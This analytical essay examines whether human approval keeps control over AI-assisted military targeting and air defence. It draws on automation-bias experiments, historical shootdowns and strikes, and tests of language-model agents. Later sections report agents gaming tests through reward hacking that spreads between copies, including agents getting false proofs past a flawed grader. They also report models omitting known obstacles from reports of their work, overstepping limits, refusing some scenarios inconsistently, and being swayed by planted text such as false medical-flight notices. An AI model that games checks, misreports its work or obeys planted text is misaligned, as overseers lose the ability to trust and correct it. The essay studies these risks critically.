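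Something about the cadets seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but it may not have been their classes on AI. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz said the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, although he added that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. But the experiment did not vary anyone's training. The cadets were also more often male than the earlier participants, came from one country instead of nine, and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. Once the statistical model accounted for who was a cadet, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

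### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A study of Israeli military personnel comes closer to real targeting. Its investigators were Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, sets out two possibilities. People might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the technology's limits and who would be accountable.

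*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 participants that tested a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The investigators found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), explanations led people to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

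This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a person, but weaker evidence on whether they check the recommendations of either. If officers approved 95% of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 85% of those that a machine recommended, they would show aversion to the machine while still approving most of its recommendations. Their extra caution might also be correct if the machine were less reliable. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, so it is hard to know how much the aversion would matter in practice.

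The effect of explanations is also hard to judge. If more detail makes officers approve more of the machine's recommendations, that helps when the recommendations are sound, but the detail could also make faulty ones more convincing. A useful follow-up study would give officers explanations for both sound and faulty recommendations and compare how often they approved each.

Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and no commander was waiting for the next target. Real approvals may be more hurried. CIGI's *AI at War* describes reports from Gaza of decisions made in under 20 seconds.

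### When people can see for themselves

An Australian team tested software that labels objects on a screen. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues 500 metres away. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with a gun, a camera or a phone. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

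The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer paper on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The trainees made 972 decisions across 24 different scenarios, about 40 for each, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. A label that reads "rifle" is also weaker advice than a recommendation to fire.

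People behave very differently when they are unsure what they saw. In two laboratory experiments on simulated decisions to kill, a robot disagreed with participants at random. Participants reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell substantially. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that the Australian gunners could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, while the robot's advice concerned threats that people had found hard to identify.

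If so, the officer at the air base is in a worse position than the Australian gunner. A guard watching the gate on a camera can compare the label with the picture, but an officer looking at a radar track sees a symbol produced by software and has little to compare it with. The harder West Point trials are closer to this situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because participants could not verify the advice. A separate acoustic sensor, or a camera on the interceptor, would give the officer something to check the symbol against.

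### Does time pressure make it worse?

Laboratory results are mixed on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. In theory they should, because checking takes effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rice and colleagues (2008), who found greater reliance on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found less when time was critical. Both results could be right, because someone with no time to check a recommendation might accept it anyway or ignore it and act on a first impression.

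Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was quite accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. But in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had started on the correct side of a clinically important threshold ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the mistakes were larger under time pressure, missing the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, averaging 0.54 compared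 with 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to show that time pressure leaves the frequency of mistakes unchanged. Some experts might also have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without AI, since people's estimates vary, and nobody repeated the task unaided. The result does not apply directly to air defence, because a pathologist can move part of the way towards a wrong estimate, while an officer either fires or does not. A small increase in the machine's influence might change the decision of an officer who is unsure but not of one who is sure.

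None of this shows how many more mistakes an officer would make with 2.5 seconds per approval instead of 5. The West Point experiment can't answer that either, because Kahn and colleagues did not report results for 7 and 10 seconds separately. If hurried officers stopped catching errors, some of the staff savings from faster approvals at the air base might not be worth making.

### What the experiments left out

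The clearest gap in the research is how people respond to rare errors. The AI at West Point was wrong about half the time, and each participant saw it only a few times. A fielded system might be right for weeks before it mislabels a helicopter. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people would check such a system less, so the West Point participants' error rates may well be too low for an officer on a long watch. Rare errors are also hard to study. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, researchers need about 50,000 decisions to observe how people respond to 50 mistakes.

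Giving their own answer before they saw the machine's probably also helped participants at West Point and in the pathology study. An officer at a console normally sees the recommendation first. People's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which Rosbach and colleagues call the anchoring effect, so an officer who sees "hostile" before looking at the track may never form an independent opinion.

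No participant had to handle dozens of tracks at once. In a swarm attack, the officer must decide which tracks to examine as well as whether their labels are right. If the machine highlights ten of forty tracks, the officer will probably look at those ten, and an error among the other thirty is an error of omission. The West Point experiment could not detect errors of omission because the AI always gave advice when it was available, and participants could not revise an answer without first receiving it.

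The advice in the military experiments was also simple. They did not test a language-model agent that could answer the officer's questions, cite intelligence reports and defend its recommendation. Such an agent might help, because the officer could ask what evidence would show that the track was friendly. But a fluent argument can also make a wrong answer sound right. Rosbach and colleagues warn that chatbots' humanlike communication can produce misplaced trust. In the robot experiments, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

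Finally, the experiments tested individuals, but military staff work under rules their superiors write. Georgia Tech (2026) argues that the success of decision-support systems in war depends more on organisational factors than on the technology. If a commander orders staff to accept every recommendation above a certain score, the staff may approve bad targets even if they have no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same point and suggest testing it with whole teams.

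Checking each target may also do little to limit the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The law does not require armed forces to attack lawful targets, and in the past they often held back partly because they could not strike everything. Officers could check all fifty carefully, find each one lawful, and still cause far more destruction than before.

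### What reduces the bias

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. These findings fit the Israeli result if the extra detail gave participants something to assess. At the air base, a note that the radar and the acoustic sensor disagree about a track's size would give the officer more to check than a confidence score would.

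Another option is to ask officers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. In a swarm attack, a unit would not have time to do this for every track, but it could do it for some. If an approval takes 5 seconds and an independent judgement adds another 5, requiring that judgement on one track in five raises the average to 6 seconds, and the officer clears eight tracks in the 50-second window instead of ten. In planned strikes, where a few minutes matter less, officers could do it every time.

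Experience also seems to help, since the more experienced pathologists relied somewhat less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a commander should not treat an officer's confidence as proof that the officer has checked its recommendation.

Units can also plant errors so that officers encounter them more often. During exercises, and perhaps on quiet watches with the weapons disconnected, instructors could feed false recommendations into the system and record which ones the officers reject. Airport security services already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans for similar reasons. Planted errors would give officers a reason to keep checking, and would let the unit measure how well they check without waiting for a real mistake.

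Training that reduces automation bias may increase algorithm aversion, so the unit should mix correct recommendations with the wrong ones it plants in exercises. Suppose a course raises the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch from 20% to 50%, but also raises the share of correct ones they reject from 2% to 10%. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the officers would stop three more wrong shots per thousand recommendations and hold back about 79 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile for strikes on buildings, but against a drone swarm it would probably get people killed.

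## What past shootdowns and strikes show

Real cases lack the controls of those experiments, but they involve frightened crews, faulty equipment and commanders in a hurry. Supporters and opponents of delegation cite the same few cases, sometimes for lessons the evidence does not support.

### The airliner shot down by USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official US investigation, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

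The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. One operator also reported a military code, which Fogarty thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He attributed the errors largely to stress and to the crew unconsciously fitting the data to their expectation of an attack.

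Kahn and colleagues credit Aegis with a correct identification, but it supplied the right height and code, from which people had to conclude that the aircraft was civilian. The large screens in the command centre did not show height, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was climbing. This was not automation bias, because a crew that relied more on the machine's data would probably have held fire.

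The case gives weaker support for letting the machine decide. The aircraft was unidentified, was flying towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings, and a simple automatic rule could have treated those facts as grounds to fire.

### Two jets lost to Patriot batteries

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed they were the target. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), they had about a minute to decide.

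The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The crew had trained more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider air picture a headquarters could have given them. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

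On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after its computer misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic-fire mode with its launchers on standby. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, apparently to prepare for a possible shot, and the system then fired without further command. American doctrine separates preparing a shot from permitting it, but in that mode the order to ready the launchers also permitted the system to fire.

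The US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) criticised the system's identification equipment, the weak links between batteries and other sensors, and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for. In 2003, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. If a computer misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

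### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Citing six anonymous intelligence officers, they wrote that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found about 10% of its results wrong. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, which would catch only the most obvious errors.

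The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, consider the account that targets were approved within seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

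None of this evidence is strong. The magazines' sources are anonymous, the military is defending its own conduct, and Kahn and colleagues address the matter in a footnote. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Commanders could have set a low threshold, and some officers could have checked very little because that threshold left them nothing to decide. If so, the main failure was in the rules those officers worked under.

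Officers could have spent longer on each name than the reported 20 seconds. Checking 37,000 names for five minutes each would take about 3,100 hours, and twenty officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in under three weeks. Five minutes is fifteen times the reported figure, though it may still be far too little for a decision to kill someone.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under.

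Investigators traced the error to old intelligence. Just Security reports that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still had it labelled as a military target. A wall had separated the school from the base by 2016, and Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the initial American inquiry pointed to a US strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list.

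The next part of the account comes from anonymous officials. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to a summary of the same CNN reporting by Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, analysts short of time updated the most threatening mobile targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and left the old entries for many lower-priority targets, including the school.

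The Pentagon has not published its findings. Cohen writes that a general from outside Central Command, the regional command, submitted a report in April, and that by early July the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for its usual in-depth review of the strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. Other sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

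#### What is known about AI's part

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the campaign, but that does not establish that Maven picked the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame.

Early accounts mostly found that the software was not at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The Army officer writing in Global Security Review also thought flawed intelligence was the more likely cause, and said people had validated the strike with satellite imagery. If they did, either the images were old or the people checking them missed a playground.

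A Bloomberg investigation in September described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises the rest of the investigation. Officials involved in the unpublished review listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with stale data and staff cuts, so the newsletter's headline goes further than the findings. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main target database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

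Erfan also says that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These reports describe two different failures, and both could have happened at different levels of the same command. Staff who assumed that Maven would catch stale data, and so did not look for it themselves, made an error of omission. Commanders who bypassed a correct warning were not trusting a machine too much. The warnings may also have been too common to help. If hundreds of targets carried the same notice that their data needed updating, staff could not have used it to single out the school.

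It is still unclear whether Maven ranked the building, whether it displayed the database warnings, and what the person who approved the strike had on screen. Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, which is consistent with any answer to these questions.

#### The hearing in September

At a hearing on military AI held by a human rights body of the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike fits that warning, since people approved it and their approval did not protect the school.

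The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups and research institutions, and none from the Pentagon or its investigation. Their testimony is informed opinion about how people and targeting software work together. The hearing was not an inquiry into the Minab strike, and the testimony adds little to what is known about its cause.

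The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks could well have identified the school, but if staff already expected too much of Maven, a new automatic check may give them another reason not to check targets themselves.

### What might have prevented each loss

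| Case | Design in use | Time to decide | Machine's output | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Human-in-the-loop | 3 min 40 s | Correct height and transponder code | A display that showed the climb |
| Tornado, 2003 | Human-in-the-loop, with automatic classification | About 1 min | Wrong: anti-radiation missile | Narrower criteria, a working transponder or a short delay |
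| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic fire | Unclear | Wrong: ballistic missile | A separate order to fire |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Human-in-the-loop | 20 s by one officer's account, which others dispute | Names of suspected militants, reportedly about 10% wrong | A stricter threshold and independent checks |
| Minab, 2026 | Human-in-the-loop | Long, for a building that could not move | Database warnings of old data; Maven's output is disputed | A recent satellite image |

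More time would probably have saved the Tornado, since the British board expected the computer to correct itself. Whether it would have helped the Vincennes is less clear, because the crew's reports grew more alarming as the airliner came closer. At Minab, extra minutes during approval would not have helped a commander looking at the old entry; the time had to be spent checking the target. If an analyst needed two hours to compare each target with recent images, fifty analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in four ten-hour days. Delay could have let mobile launchers escape, but that risk did not apply to a building beside a naval base.

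Requiring a person's approval would probably have changed the outcome only for the F/A-18. People had approved the other strikes, and a supervisor with a veto would have seen the same misleading information. A second opinion from outside the crew looks more useful. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the airliner was not a threat, but his view played no part in the decision to fire. A headquarters with a fuller air picture might have recognised the Tornado, and a civilian-harm specialist might have looked up the school.

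Better data would have helped in nearly every case, particularly data from a source other than the one that produced the error. For Minab, that source could have been a public service such as Google Maps. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with such services and refer any mismatch to a person. The Vincennes is the exception, because the crew already had the right data and needed to see it more clearly.

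### The cases that nobody investigates

Human approval was in use in four of these five cases, but it was also in use in nearly all lethal strikes in these wars. Most mistakes would therefore have had a person's approval even if approval prevented many others, so the four cases don't count against it. Comparing designs would require knowing how many wrong shots occurred under each design and on how many occasions it could have gone wrong.

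Even then, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly jets, so two of those eleven engagements, or 18%, were wrong. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, although only the first makes the system look unacceptably dangerous. The first is more useful for deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire, and the second for estimating the risk to a pilot who has to fly past one.

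Investigators also rarely examine successes. A tally may include a crew's correct decision to shoot down a missile after ten seconds' thought, but nobody reconstructs what each operator saw and said. Investigators also don't usually examine cases in which an officer refuses a wrong recommendation, although such refusals are the main benefit of human approval.

The harm from waiting is even harder to see, because deaths from a successful attack are usually attributed to the enemy. The frigate USS Stark is an exception. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired a shot, and its Phalanx gun was not in automatic mode. The Navy investigated because the loss was so great. If slow approval lets one drone hit a fuel truck, there may be no inquiry. A navy that studied only the Stark would learn to fire sooner, but the Vincennes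 incident, fourteen months later in the same waters, supports waiting longer.

Researchers can avoid some of this bias by studying every strike in a campaign instead of only its worst mistake. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. This is better evidence on whether AI makes strikes safer than any single disaster. But during the same period, in 2017, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have increased civilian harm regardless of the software analysts used.

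## How reliable would an AI agent be as the one who authorises?

The machines in those cases stored records, classified objects or followed fixed rules for firing. An agent with engagement authority would also choose what to look at and interpret its orders. Hardly any public evidence covers that job directly. The closest evidence comes from tests of language models on military scenarios and from studies of agents doing civilian work.

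### Who frames the question

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents can make human approval almost meaningless before anyone asks for it. The argument concerns agents that merge intelligence and manage a battle, even where a person still approves each strike:

1. Such an agent takes over initiative. It decides which sensor to use, when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person.
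2. It also takes over interpretation. It breaks a commander's order into smaller goals, reorders them as the situation changes, and reads new reports in the light of what it has stored about earlier ones.
3. Which target a force strikes depends mainly on the commander's intentions and on the information that identifies targets. The agent processes both.
4. Human judgement counts only if it helps to explain and justify the outcome.
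5. A person who approves a strike from the agent's selection therefore does not supply the judgement that governments say they want to keep.

At the air base, an agent might have a doubtful radar track and an acoustic sensor that could settle the doubt. It skips the sensor because its memory holds several false readings from windy nights, and it shows the officer a track marked "hostile". The officer approves the shot, but the agent answered the hard question, whether the drone was hostile, before the officer saw anything.

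Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

According to the paper, nobody outside the armed forces knows how far they have got with such agents. There is no public evidence, for instance, that Anduril's command software, Lattice, relies on a language model. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in ordinary language.

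### Staff officers filter too

Filtering alone need not remove human judgement, because commanders have always worked from other people's selections. An intelligence officer picks three reports out of three hundred, and a planning team offers two options out of many. The police officer in Davidovic's example is human, so the example shows that a bad filter can undermine the judgement of the person at the end of the process, whether a human or a machine does the filtering. The strike on the school in Minab is consistent with this, since people had failed to update the database entry behind it.

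The reply succeeds against the strongest form of the argument. A commander's judgement can still help to explain a strike if the commander knows how the filter works, can question it, and would have refused if the facts had looked different. An agent may make each of these conditions harder to meet. Several copies of one model will often agree for the same bad reason, so the commander loses the disagreement that staff officers from different branches provide. If the commander asks an agent what it left out, its account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the result. People's accounts of their reasons are unreliable too, but colleagues who watched them work can correct them. An agent also makes so many small choices that, as Davidovic argues, any real-time overseer would have to be another AI system.

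People can at least check some of what an agent discards. Suppose it discards 200 reports in an hour, and ten of them matter. An analyst who reads ten of the 200 at random has about a 40% chance of finding one that matters, and one who reads fifty has a 95% chance. A staff planning strikes on buildings could do this check every hour. Nobody could do it in a 50-second decision window, so the comparison with staff officers is much stronger for planned strikes than for a swarm.

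Scale AI wants more human judgement for lethal functions but says that intelligence fusion and battle management can take on more machine support sooner. Davidovic argues that this draws the line in the wrong place, because merging the intelligence already does much to determine whom to hit. An essay from the US National Defense University comes closer to an answer by proposing that people keep continuous influence over "framing, thresholds, and intent". At the air base, officers could decide before an attack which tracks need a second sensor, and engineers could put that rule into ordinary software that the agent cannot reinterpret. Davidovic also recommends such fixed components, but does not expect them to restore human judgement over the whole process.

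### Reading the rules of engagement

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model acted as a tactical commander and drafted a course of action. Military law experts turned the legal rules into checklists, which three language models used to score the answers.

| Model | Complied with the law | Refused to answer | Named the legal limits that applied |
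|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% | 70.1–78.3% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% | 25.4–30.2% |

The tests took place in January and February 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the top scores are probably out of date. Small differences near the top mean little because all three models used as judges were also being tested. The scenarios deliberately put models in legally difficult situations, and an agent facing forty drones over an empty field would have fewer chances to break the law.

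Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify that a rule applied. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. When Li and colleagues let five of the models reason at length before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.5%. They suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

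Refusing to answer does not violate the law, but an agent that refused to act on nearly one swarm in five would be a poor air defence. The refusals were also inconsistent. All three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

The small models' results matter for advance authority, because an interceptor drone that loses its link can use only the model it carries. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, where a decision took about 27 to 31 seconds. Compressing the models cut that to between 17 and 20 seconds, but the lowest-scoring model's legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. Newer small models may do much better, and a fixed base could house a server. But an agent will still tend to be weakest when the link is lost, which is when advocates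 most want it to act alone.

Two other, less detailed tests support the same conclusion. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found large differences in how well they followed doctrine. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three now-outdated models through 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

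### Strange conditions and planted data

Rules only help an agent that has the facts right, so Li and colleagues deleted parts of each scenario or replaced them with conflicting reports from sources that looked credible. They scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1 on target selection, use of forces, timing and protection of the model's own side. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it removed, and 0.52 with 60% removed. Conflicting reports did more damage than deletions, and replacing 40% of the information with them lowered the score to 0.48.

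The way the models failed is more worrying than their scores. They seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification when information was missing. If they had troop numbers but not the location of civilians, they often planned from the troop numbers alone. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other, whereas a human officer would usually at least notice the conflict. Human officers would also do worse with 40% of their intelligence corrupted, but Li and colleagues give no human scores for comparison.

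Unfamiliar settings had a similar effect. The same model scored 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities, and every model did worse against irregular forces than in wars between states. An agent that did well in trials over a desert range could therefore perform worse at a base beside a town.

An opponent can create these conditions deliberately. In a simulated drone defence described in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a cheap model sent one of its four defenders after a contact that a stronger model had identified as a civilian camera drone. This single example gives no error rate, but it shows how a decoy could draw away a quarter of a defence. An attacker could also exploit the stronger model's skill by disguising an armed drone as a camera drone so that the agent spares it.

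Agents also read text, which older air-defence software does not. An enemy who gets a false notice of a medical flight into a shared report might persuade the agent to hold fire along that route. A false report that the enemy has captured some friendly drones could persuade it to fire on them. The safest response is to let such text make the agent more cautious but never less, so that no written message can turn a protected track into a target. A person or a second sensor would still have to check notices of medical flights, because a false one could still make the agent hold fire.

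### Doubts that drop out of the summary

An officer who relies on an agent's report needs to know what the agent failed to do. Evidence from civilian work is discouraging. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", although they scored about the same on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions.

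None of this testing was military, and other behaviour has improved. OpenAI tested whether models overstep their limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. Because improvement has been uneven, a force that adopts a new model cannot assume it is better in every respect that matters.

Suppose the commander tells the agent to confirm each track with the acoustic sensor, and the sensor fails. An agent with the same habit might mark thirty tracks "checked" without mentioning the failure, and the officer would believe that each track had two independent readings when it had only one, from the radar. Engineers can prevent this mistake by having the sensor's software report its status directly to the officer's screen, and by making it impossible to mark a track "checked" without a reading. Omissions that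 nobody has anticipated are harder to prevent, such as when the agent leaves out a report it considered irrelevant.

### One error in every copy

Suppose a new friendly drone comes into service and officers at twenty bases each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for an enemy one. On average one base will get it wrong, and the chance that all twenty do is practically zero. If twenty copies of one agent guard those bases instead, and they all read the drone the same way, the average is still one base, but there is a 95% chance that none makes the mistake and a 5% chance that they all do. A force can usually recover from one such error, but it could lose much of its drone fleet if all twenty bases made the error on the same night.

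For the same reason, using a second copy to check the first doesn't help much. If three agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in about one case in 8,000. If a fifth of each agent's errors come from a flaw all three share, they will be wrong together in at least one case in 100. However, engineers who find a shared flaw can correct it in every copy at once, which isn't possible with officers.

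Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade the trick that would get past it. Most of the detailed results come from one OpenAI model:

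- Working alone, 7% of agents cheated.
- When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated.
- An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.
- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Warnings from honest agents also cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds.

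Something similar happened at Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected, by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but had no tools to stop the cheating.

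All of these agents were doing mathematics or programming, so we can only guess whether the same thing would happen in air defence, though the conditions for it would exist. An agent short of time might identify one drone and label the whole formation hostile, a shortcut that American doctrine warns about. If the engagement log then recorded thirty successful kills, agents at other bases that read the log might treat the shortcut as approved practice. A force could reduce the risk by keeping engagements out of the shared log until a person has reviewed them. It could also start each watch with a fresh agent. When Vaid replaced agents with new ones that had only the old ones' notes, 39% of the replacements cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% rate among agents that had never seen a cheat.

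### Three thousand trials without a mistake

A commander might reasonably ask for proof that an agent fires wrongly less than once in 1,000 chances. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to push that probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

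Under what statisticians call the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no errors. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,750 trials. Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that errs on average once in 3,000 trials has a third of the permitted error rate, but only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

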